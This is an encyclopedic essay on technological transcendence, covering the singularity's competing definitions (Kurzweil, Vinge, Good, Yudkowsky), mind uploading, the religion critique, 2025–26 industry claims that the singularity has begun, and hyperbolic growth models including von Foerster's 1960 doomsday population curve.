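# Technological transcendence: the singularity, mind uploading and one algorithm for all human knowledge

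## What "transcendence" means and the three ideas joined under it

Technological transcendence is the idea that technology could remove limits that have always applied to humans, such as the slowness of the brain or the certainty of death. The term covers three expectations. The technological singularity is a supposed point after which human minds no longer set the pace of technological change, or can no longer foresee its course. Mind uploading is the transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The third, which rarely gets its own name, is a single algorithm that would hold all human knowledge and use it to solve the world's problems. Admirers and critics tend to treat the three as a package, which makes it easy to assume wrongly that evidence for one supports the others.

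### From theology to computing

The word "transcendence" comes from the Latin *transcendere*, to climb over or beyond, and has religious and philosophical meanings that don't involve technology. In theology, it is the aspect of God that lies outside the material universe and its laws. Its opposite is immanence, God's presence within the world. Philosophers adopted the word for whatever exceeds possible experience. Kant, for instance, called a claim about the soul or the universe as a whole transcendent when it went beyond anything experience could test. More loosely, people are said to transcend the human condition for a while during prayer or meditation.

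Science fiction kept the theme of transcendence but changed how it is achieved. The SF Encyclopedia, a reference work on the genre, describes stories of escape from the bonds of matter. Some are unhappy, such as Isaac Asimov's "Eyes Do More Than See" (1965), in which humans who have become immortal beings of energy mourn the bodies they gave up. Engineers then began to use the word for things they expected to see. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to a future machine in the subtitle of his 1999 book *Robot*, "Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind". In *The Singularity Is Near*, subtitled "When Humans Transcend Biology", the inventor Kurzweil (2005) applied it to people, promising that the singularity will let us "transcend these limitations of our biological bodies and brains". The limitations he means are that neurons work several million times more slowly than electronic circuits, that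 bodies break down and need constant upkeep, and that much human thought is "derivative, petty, and circumscribed". Overcoming them requires only a better arrangement of ordinary matter, not a second, immaterial world.

The computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993) was warier in *Technological Singularity*. He thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers would let people take part in "a kind of transcendence", but admitted that some of his own suggestions for doing so were "a little scary".

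In the 2014 film *Transcendence*, the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Will Caster gives an early lecture predicting a sentient machine with more analytic power than everyone ever born combined, as well as human emotion and self-awareness. According to the film database IMDb, he then says, "Some scientists refer to this as 'the Singularity.' I call it 'Transcendence.'" Caster is talking about a machine. Uploading enters the plot only after an anti-technology group shoots him. Before he dies, his wife Evelyn copies his mind into a computer, and she then connects it to the internet.

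The uploaded Will then does mostly good works. Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, lists making people healthier and stronger, regrowing forests and cleaning waterways. But Evelyn eventually turns against him and persuades him to accept a virus that destroys him, and the internet goes down too. The science-fiction critic Westfahl (2014), in *The Colossus of Northern California*, points out that the machines that heal patients for free also implant a device through which Will can control them. One opponent accuses him of wanting to "create a god". The plot thus combines a superhuman machine, an uploaded man and an apparently all-knowing being who repairs the world in one character, and a viewer could easily leave thinking they were one invention.

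### Removing a limit and pushing it back

As a working definition, transcendence is a technological change that removes a limit on human beings. Ordinary progress only pushes the limit back, so it still holds, but later or further out.

Glasses are an easy case. They bend light so that an ageing eye can focus on a page again, but the eye still does the seeing, and glasses can't help once the retina has died.

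Writing is a harder case. Before writing, whatever no living person remembered was lost. Writing ended that, so in one sense it did remove a limit, but it left a limit on how much one person can take in. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years gets through about 2.6 billion words, or some 33,000 books of ordinary length. That reader knows far more than anyone could in a world without books, but has read only a small fraction of the many millions of books in a national library.

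The same distinction applies to vaccines. Vaccination eradicated smallpox and so removed the limit that disease imposed, but the people it saved still died of other causes.

So whether a technology counts as transcendent depends on which limit one names, and people can choose the limit to get the answer they want. Any good invention transcends a narrow enough limit, while nothing will ever transcend one as wide as the laws of physics. The definition is therefore useful only if the limit is fixed beforehand, and each of the three ideas has a different one.

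For the singularity, the limit to be transcended is the pace of human invention. Computers already speed up parts of research, but human thought still limits the overall pace as long as a person has to choose the problem or check the result. Machines would remove that limit if they did all of the work, including designing better machines. Physical limits would remain, because experiments and factories would still take time.

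Mind uploading aims to end the mind's dependence on the biological brain. Medicine has lengthened the brain's working life, but nobody can back up a brain. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, quotes Moravec as saying that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of a person's death. An upload would depend on hardware and electricity, which also fail, but a copy could survive the failure. Kurzweil expects people to live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever.

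For the all-knowing algorithm, the limit is how much one mind can know, and the definition fits slightly less well. A machine that knew everything would leave each person knowing as little as before, but it could remove a limit on the knowledge people can apply to a problem. For example, a doctor could treat a patient whose illness matches a report that no one in the hospital has ever read. Of the three ideas, only uploading has to change what a human being is, since a singularity or an all-knowing algorithm could change what gets done around people without changing them.

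### Algorithms, models and levels of AI

It is loose to say that an algorithm "holds" knowledge, because this blurs the difference between a learning algorithm and the model it produces. An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to carry out step by step. Long division is one, and it contains no knowledge except how to divide. A learning algorithm extracts patterns from data. In the usual modern kind, the computer makes a guess about an example, measures how wrong the guess was, and adjusts a large collection of numbers so that the next guess is slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The trained model consists of the final numbers and the formula that uses them to turn an input into an output.

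The knowledge is stored in the trained model, which can contain hundreds of billions of numbers. The learning algorithm may be quite short. Kurzweil observes that a few pages of formulas can state the principles behind speech recognition. Someone who hopes for "one algorithm for everything" may therefore want either a procedure that could learn anything, which computer scientists call a universal learner, or a model that has already learned it all.

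A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in huge quantities of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which are the closest thing so far to a single store of what people have written.

Two more terms describe how capable a system is. Human-level AI is most often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) deliberately define it simply as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Superintelligence is a system that outperforms people, or even large groups of experts, on nearly every cognitive task. A machine could do the work of a competent accountant, translator and programmer and still fall well short of superintelligence. Both terms concern only performance, so Caster's machine would be a superintelligence whether or not it had the feelings he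 wants it to have.

### How the three ideas come apart

A singularity does not require uploading. Vinge lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise, none of which involves moving a mind out of the brain: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Even the writers whom Geraci groups with Moravec and Kurzweil disagree about uploading. Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

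Uploading doesn't need a singularity either. Suppose a laboratory copies one dying physicist's brain in enough detail, and the copy thinks at the old speed. The physicist has perhaps escaped death, but physics has the same number of physicists as before. The copy might even be slower than the original, since Vinge mentions that an artificial human-equivalent mind on weak hardware could be "literally slow". Speed alone may not be enough for a singularity. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. A million fast copies of good engineers might well set off a singularity, but that is a further claim that depends on what copies cost and how fast they run.

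An all-knowing system could exist without a singularity or mind uploading. A model that had absorbed every book, paper and database could answer any question that somebody had already answered, and it could connect findings from fields whose specialists never meet. People might use it as a reference library while laboratory work still set the pace of discovery and they remained in their biological bodies. A singularity could also happen without an all-knowing system, since machines that had taken over the design of chips and AI systems could improve rapidly while knowing nothing about medieval law or how to bake bread.

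The three ideas often appear together because computing power connects them. Kurzweil joins them within the first three pages of his opening chapter, where accelerating technology leads to machines that "encompass all human knowledge and proficiency" and then to an escape from biology. In Geraci's reconstruction of the argument Kurzweil shares with Moravec, exponential progress in computers produces machines of superhuman intelligence, the same period of progress yields enough understanding of the brain to copy a mind into a machine, and the copied mind can then learn whatever it likes.

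There is also an understandable motive for joining uploading to the singularity. A singularity that happened only to machines could be very bad for people, and Vinge counts human extinction among the possibilities. His "most extravagant" hope was that humans would become their own successors. Uploading gives people a place in the new order, and that place has become central to the theory over time. In a later passage quoted by the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS), Kurzweil describes minds that merge with superintelligence and calls this "the core of my definition of the Singularity".

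This causal story is coherent, but each step could fail independently. Fast computers might give us very capable machines without improving brain scanning. A model might contain all the knowledge in print but be poor at discovering anything beyond it. All three ideas together can be no more probable than the least probable one. Better language models are evidence about the single algorithm for all human knowledge and, to some extent, about a singularity, but they are hardly evidence about uploading.

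### The charge that this is religion

The SF Encyclopedia describes the usual outcome of a singularity as "a kind of Transcendence stripped of mysticism". It also quotes the best-known jibe about the idea, from a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) who calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that Christ will lift the faithful to heaven in the Rapture. The phrase now circulates mostly as "the rapture of the nerds".

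Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation within the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds a counterpart to each in popular books on robotics: resentment of the limits of bodily life, hope for a virtual world full of intelligent machines, and the expectation of entering it as software, with endless copies to prevent death. Geraci's later paper adds that technological evolution takes over the role of God's plan, and that there is a form of resurrection, because Moravec and Kurzweil think future minds could simulate the dead closely enough to bring them back.

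The theologian William Grassie, whom CTNS quotes, calls the movement "a kind of secular religion". Fisher and Severini recount that when a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he replied "Not yet". In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds that the present-day successors of Moravec and Kurzweil share their dream that technology will free the body from death and the mind from matter.

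The resemblance to religion doesn't settle whether the claims are true. A drug company that promises life to dying patients also offers a sort of salvation, and we can still learn from a clinical trial whether the drug works. People can believe something for religious reasons and turn out to be right, as the nerds in MacLeod's novel do. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, an essay in Religion Dispatches, Geraci calls the movement "a genuine religious tradition" but says it is "totally unclear" whether its claims are correct. The resemblance is also limited. Geraci and Robinson cite Noreen Herzfeld, who found the advocates of a posthuman future at odds with most of what Christianity means by transcendence.

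The objection does have force against the combination of these ideas. Geraci compares the West with Japan, where Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories brought in their first robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Robots found a place in religious life there without any promise that people would move into machines and live forever. One comparison between two cultures cannot prove much, but it suggests that people expect a new age and a new body together partly because of an inherited picture of heaven, and that engineering alone would not have produced this expectation.

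It is also a reason to be careful with dates, because people who hope to escape death have a stake in transcendence happening soon. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal output, expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That year has passed without this happening. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

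## Three definitions of the technological singularity

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a break in human history is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

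These are Ulam's words, and they may not follow von Neumann's closely. They don't mention a date or intelligent machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. Kurzweil gives the example of 1/x, which is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Near an essential singularity, by contrast, the function doesn't settle towards any value, not even infinity. Ulam may have meant the technical term or may just have liked the sound of it. His sentence combines the idea that change is speeding up with the idea that it eventually leads to a break, and later writers disagreed about which part mattered. Vinge thought von Neumann had only "normal progress" in mind and had missed the important part, the creation of minds greater than ours.

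### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" so loosely that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. Fisher and Severini cite a later count of nine overlapping theories, but Yudkowsky's three are enough to show the main disagreements.

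The school he calls accelerating change starts from the fact that technology helps people produce more technology. Its core claim is that change therefore speeds up, so the last few decades are a poor guide to the next few. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, defines it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". In his models the rate of progress doubles every decade, so twenty years' worth of progress at the year-2000 rate would take only fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven.

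Kurzweil likes to cite experts who forgot about doubling. In 1990, he recalls, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years. In 2003, the Human Genome Project announced that it had finished. But Kurzweil chose this example after he knew the result. In the same chapter, he predicted that drugs letting people eat as much as they want without gaining weight would be available in five to ten years. No such drug had arrived by 2015, and the obesity drugs that have succeeded since then work mainly by reducing appetite. Evidently, we can't predict when a particular medicine will work from a smooth curve in the cost of reading DNA.

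Vinge belongs to the school that Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. "Prediction horizon" is a plainer name. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play chess as well as it did.

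In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls a January 1983 opinion piece he wrote for the magazine Omni his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The piece, which the mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, predicts that after we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". By 1993 Vinge had noticed that his fellow science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable quite soon, and even an empire within the solar system seemed to lie behind the wall.

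The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from a 1965 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which Vinge quotes. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people had to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Kurzweil also quotes the passage but stops just before this condition.

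In Yudkowsky's version, the core claim is that smarter minds can make still smarter minds, in a feedback loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to an average of 1.1 others, the tenth round contains about 2.6 times as many improvements as the start. If the average is 0.9, it contains about a third as many, and the process dies out. Yudkowsky advocates this school, so he isn't a neutral judge of the other two, but his classification doesn't depend on his being right about the intelligence explosion.

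He also holds definitions to a useful standard, that something should follow from them. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky objects that nothing follows from this. Any history in which technological development eventually slows has such a moment, whether or not anything remarkable happens.

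### Where the definitions conflict

Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. If Vinge's strong claim is right, they are trying to predict the decisions of minds that no human can follow. If there is an intelligence explosion, the curve no longer applies, because it records how fast human engineers improved chips and humans are no longer doing that work.

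Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to continue the existing curve of accelerating change, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it would make the curve useless for predicting what follows. Kurzweil considers the objection that change can't keep accelerating because people would be unable to keep up, and answers that the shift from biological to machine intelligence "will enable the trend to continue". Past data can't settle the disagreement, because human minds produced all the progress it records.

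Their timetables differ accordingly. Kurzweil predicts human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, a sixteen-year gap that is very long by the standards of a fast intelligence explosion. Vinge expects that once human-equivalent machines are possible, superhuman ones will follow "shortly thereafter", and he asks what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the singularity.

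Kurzweil also treats the horizon as less of a barrier. He says that looking past it is "difficult, although not impossible", and predicts that by the end of the century machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than ours. He also insists that growth rates will stay finite and that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". On his account, then, the singularity is a very large difference of degree that looks like a difference in kind only to people who haven't merged with machines.

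Vinge too based his window of 2005 to 2030 on a trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware. This is consistent with a prediction horizon, because one can estimate when the horizon will arrive without knowing what lies beyond it. But Vinge later became suspicious of extrapolating trends. His slides for a conference of computer engineers, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), advise against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and recommend working out a variety of credible scenarios.

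Good's claim doesn't require smooth progress or a horizon beyond which events become incomprehensible. Progress could stall for fifty years before someone built the first ultraintelligent machine, and his explosion could still follow. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the ascent need not be a smooth exponential. Good's proviso that the machine tell us how to keep it under control also assumes that we could understand its instructions.

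### Three test cases

Three cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, a farmer in the year 1300 tries to picture the railways and cotton mills of 1850. In the second, a machine is smarter than any person but needs thirty years to design a successor, which is only slightly better. In the third, an economy's machines are no cleverer than ordinary workers but are so cheap and numerous that output doubles in a year, and then again in six months.

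| Case | Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Prediction horizon (Vinge) | Intelligence explosion (Good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution, for a medieval farmer | No, one step on a longer curve | No, though it was unforeseeable | No |
| Superhuman mind that improves slowly | No | Yes | No |
| Very fast growth with no superhuman mind | Yes | No | No |

The farmer's case is less clear than the table suggests. Industry transformed human life irreversibly, so the wording of Kurzweil's definition seems to fit. He excludes the industrial revolution only because he has a much faster period in mind. On his chart of history, it is one of many milestones, between the printing press and the telephone.

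For Vinge, the answer depends on what the horizon means. If it only means that people can't foresee what comes next, then the farmer faced one, and so has almost everyone else. In *Re: Black Goo*, part of an early online debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) noted that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it is relative to the observer. It would not happen for someone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if computing power grew explosively around them. Vinge avoids this problem by making superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, which rules out the cotton mills.

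The slow superhuman mind meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but no explosion follows, so if such a machine is possible, his word "unquestionably" is too strong. It would still bring about a singularity in Vinge's sense. Vinge expected rapid progress, but he later reduced his position to two points that don't include speed. According to Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. In a reply to him, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, quotes the next line, where Vinge says that the form of the post-human environment is "not at all specified".

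Very fast growth without superhuman minds would satisfy Kurzweil's definition if it changed life as deeply as he describes. Vinge considered this case but didn't count it as a singularity, writing that without superhumanity we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Such growth isn't an intelligence explosion either, though machines good enough at ordinary work to produce it might eventually start one.

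No case meets all three definitions of a singularity. Evidence of faster growth therefore doesn't show that anyone has built a superhuman mind, and building one wouldn't by itself show that growth was about to accelerate.

### What is special about the prediction horizon

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, with or without superhuman machines. He rejected what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws which let us foretell its future. According to the review *Historical Laws*, he reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that we can't predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods, so we can't predict the future course of history.

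The argument depends mostly on its second step, which rests on the idea that predicting a discovery in full means making it. Anyone in 1850 who could have written down what Einstein would publish in 1915 would already have had the general theory of relativity. Popper still allowed for some social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. A writer in Mises Wire, an economics publication, considers the reply that Marx, one of Popper's main targets, described only tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. He points out that even if this is a fair defence of Marx, Popper's argument still applies to anyone who does claim to predict the course of history.

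Popper's argument is a problem for Kurzweil's strong claim. When Kurzweil gives a date for a machine with human-level intelligence, he is predicting that someone will have found the necessary software by then. That is a prediction about knowledge, and he can't derive it from a hardware curve. He can answer that he predicts quantities, such as the price of computation, and that we can expect chips to get cheaper without knowing how engineers will manage it, but this is a reasonable answer only for prices.

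It causes a different problem for Vinge, because it makes his horizon look ordinary. A participant in a 1998 online discussion, *Re: The Singularity*, remarked that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and that people in 1898 did no better with 1998. Another participant asked for an argument that prediction becomes unusually hard at some special time, instead of reminders that it is always hard. This is a fair demand, and there are three possible answers.

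One reason the future could become harder to predict is speed. If a century of discoveries arrived in a year, a forecaster who can usually see ten years ahead might see only a few weeks. That would be frightening to live through, but it is the familiar difficulty of forecasting on a shorter timescale, and very fast growth would cause it even without a superhuman mind.

A better answer is that we might be unable to understand the discoveries even after somebody had made them. The participant who mentioned 1798 took this to be Vinge's real worry, an inability to imagine the possibilities. He pointed out that in ordinary history people do imagine some of them, as Benjamin Franklin did in the eighteenth century when he thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival. The medieval farmer couldn't have predicted the steam engine, but an engineer could have explained one to him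 in an afternoon, which nobody could do for a dog. If superhuman minds are as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, Vinge is describing something new. But this comparison assumes, without showing it, that we couldn't understand their discoveries. Language and mathematics let people follow proofs they could never have found, and no one knows the limits of that ability.

The last answer concerns who makes the important decisions. Forecasts about people succeed partly because human nature changes slowly. Our farmer could have confidently predicted that people in 1850 would marry, quarrel over land and worry about their children, without knowing what a railway was. If minds with other needs made the important decisions, forecasters could no longer rely on this either. Unlike Popper's argument, which is about unknown knowledge, this one is about unknown motives, so it could apply to I. J. Good's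 last invention even if we understood every machine it designed.

Vinge made the strongest form of his claim to Wired magazine in 1995, saying that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity, according to Elon University's collection of early predictions. A good reply is that physical laws would still hold. A superhuman engineer would need energy and couldn't build a perpetual-motion machine. (Kurzweil allows that there may be a way around the speed of light, though he calls it highly speculative.) The opposing view in the 1998 thread was that physical law excludes too little to be of much use. In *Re: The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) replied that this was the wrong test. He argued that a forecaster doesn't have to exclude anything with certainty, because better probabilities already make a forecast more accurate.

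Knowing a posthuman's goals would also help us predict its behaviour. Someone who can't predict a single move by Deep Blue can still predict that it will beat them, because its goal is to win and it plays well. Nobody equates a predictable chess champion with a wind-up toy, though one participant in the thread claimed that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from one. A contribution to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) notes that ants can predict some aspects of human behaviour without any understanding of our mental life. We might be able to predict some behaviour of superhuman minds in the same way.

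The chess example is limited, though, because people gave Deep Blue a fixed goal, while a mind that redesigns itself might change its goals. So the reply refutes "completely unknowable" but does little to weaken Vinge's more careful 1998 phrase, "qualitatively less understandable".

### The dates, and the claims that it has begun

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. In 1993, Vinge said he believed it would happen within the next thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He also gave a more careful window of 2005 to 2030, because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent three decades promising results within thirty years. That window has about four years left.

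In 1993 he admitted that a singularity might not be possible, but argued that if it is, human competitiveness makes it inevitable. In *the stars are not too far*, a later essay for the science-fiction site Reactor, he called the singularity the most plausible future that isn't a catastrophe, but added that serious people should also think about what follows if it doesn't come.

Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, usually giving the year as 2029, and expects the singularity in 2045. A machine passes the test if a judge exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a person. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel to his book. Passing the test in 2029 would therefore not be a singularity by his definition, although a machine that exceeded human intelligence that year would fall within Vinge's window.

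Some of the people building AI now say the singularity has started. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as writing in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, both men were saying we are in the singularity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred to say we are "standing in the foothills". Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoided the word and spoke of "the AI exponential".

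These statements are easier to judge once we know which definition each speaker is using. Altman uses Vinge's image of the event horizon, but he treats it as a point of no return, whereas for Vinge the horizon hides what lies beyond it. "Takeoff" is the usual word for the start of an intelligence explosion, so Altman's claim is closest to Good's definition. Musk gave as his reason in 2026 that AI "is already superhuman at many things". This resembles Vinge's definition, which depends on superhuman minds. But pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, and both Vinge and Good required much more than superhuman ability at many things. Amodei's phrase belongs with accelerating change. Hassabis's foothills suggest a climb that gets steeper, which fits accelerating change best, though he could also mean the early stage of an explosion.

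Axios defines the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. This is a weak version of Good's idea, because it requires the loop only to begin, not to run away. Computers have long helped engineers design computers. A woman raises this objection in an imaginary conversation in Kurzweil's 2005 book, and Charles Darwin answers that human designers are still guiding the machines.

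Axios, whose article takes the industry's claims seriously, reports that in 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Klainerman, a sceptic about AI in general, also concludes that people still direct the process, based on particular systems. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a learning framework that people had set. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve has proposed improvements to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. He argues that each system improves part of the machinery, but none comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general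 intelligence.

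## Growth curves that do and do not reach a singularity

People who agree that AI systems have begun to improve AI systems can still expect very different futures, because this loop can follow several growth curves. Some of the formulas for these curves reach infinity on a date one can calculate, while others keep accelerating but remain finite at every date.

### Doubling times that shrink

The usual equation for growth that feeds on itself is

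dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is whatever grows, such as a population or the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is its growth per unit of time. The constant k scales dA/dt. The exponent p determines how strongly dA/dt depends on A, so whenever A doubles, dA/dt is multiplied by 2^p. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) starts from this equation to study AI systems that build better AI systems.

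If p is 0, the speed never changes and A grows in a straight line. If p is 1, doubling A doubles its speed, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. This is exponential growth, as in a savings account with a fixed interest rate. If p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential.

If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles its speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth. The doubling times shrink by the same factor every time, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and at the end of that period the formula reaches infinity. For a process that starts at size A₀, the end comes at

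t* = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p − 1))

This date is the finite-time singularity. Suppose p is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The next takes 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and the total approaches 24 months without passing it. The table compares this with exponential growth, and with the same hyperbolic loop when no doubling can take less than 3 months.

| Month | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) | Hyperbolic, no doubling under 3 months |
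|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | infinite | 16 |
| 36 | 8 | no meaningful value | 256 |

The 3-month floor removes the singularity, but by month 36 the loop with the floor has still reached 32 times the level of the exponential. Up to month 21 it is identical to the loop that reaches infinity, so nobody could distinguish the two loops by their growth during that time.

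Any p above 1 produces a singularity, but the date depends heavily on how far p is above 1. With a first doubling of 12 months and p at 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years. With p at 1.01, it takes about 145 years, and for most of that time the curve would look exponential.

### An exponential singles out no date

A curve with a constant doubling time looks the same from every point on it. Suppose computing power doubles every two years. A plot of the previous thirty years made in 1990 shows a long, almost flat stretch and then a steep rise at the right-hand edge. A plot of the previous thirty years made in 2020 shows the same shape, with larger numbers on the vertical axis. People looking at either plot when it was made could conclude that the curve was just taking off. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upwards stand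 for equal multiplications, the bend disappears and both plots become straight lines with the same slope.

Forecasters can still use an exponential to date a threshold, such as the year when a computer of a given price reaches a given speed, but they have to choose the threshold themselves. Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity therefore depends on the level of machine intelligence that he considers decisive. A hyperbola, by contrast, goes to infinity at a date set by the curve itself, so forecasters with enough data can estimate the date by fitting the curve.

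### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity in 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

The exact day was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the date had a statistical uncertainty of five and a half years either way. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had in the previous two thousand years.

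The reasoning behind the curve was serious, though. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose numbers level off. Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that a larger population of a species able to communicate might grow faster per head, because its members, like people, can form coalitions against nature and so might cope better with their environment. They estimated the strength of this effect from the data, and the result corresponds to an exponent p of about 2.01, almost the same as in the example above.

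The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7% on average. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also argued that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true in years, but in population they were extrapolating from about three billion people to infinity. Extended backward, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

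The forecast held up well for three decades after publication. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. The next table compares mid-year populations, in billions, from the published formula and from rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
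| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The real population was ahead of the curve until the early 1990s. The mathematician Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994, whereas IBTimes UK reports that it fell behind from about 1993. On the UN figures, the population crosses the curve at about the start of 1994.

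In UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the population growth rate to the early 1960s, within a few years of von Foerster's paper. The population was then growing at just over 2% a year, faster than the roughly 1.5% in the formula, so it moved ahead of the formula's curve. To stay on the curve, growth had to speed up to 2.1% a year by 1980 and 2.7% by 1990, but it slowed to below 2%. The earlier lead hid this slowdown for about thirty years, so anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the formula was still working long after its mechanism had failed.

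### Why it had worked, and what broke

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of the long acceleration in a 1993 paper covering the last million years. As Ord summarises it, Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. A population twice as large would then grow at twice the rate, and so add people four times as fast, which is the equation above with p equal to 2.

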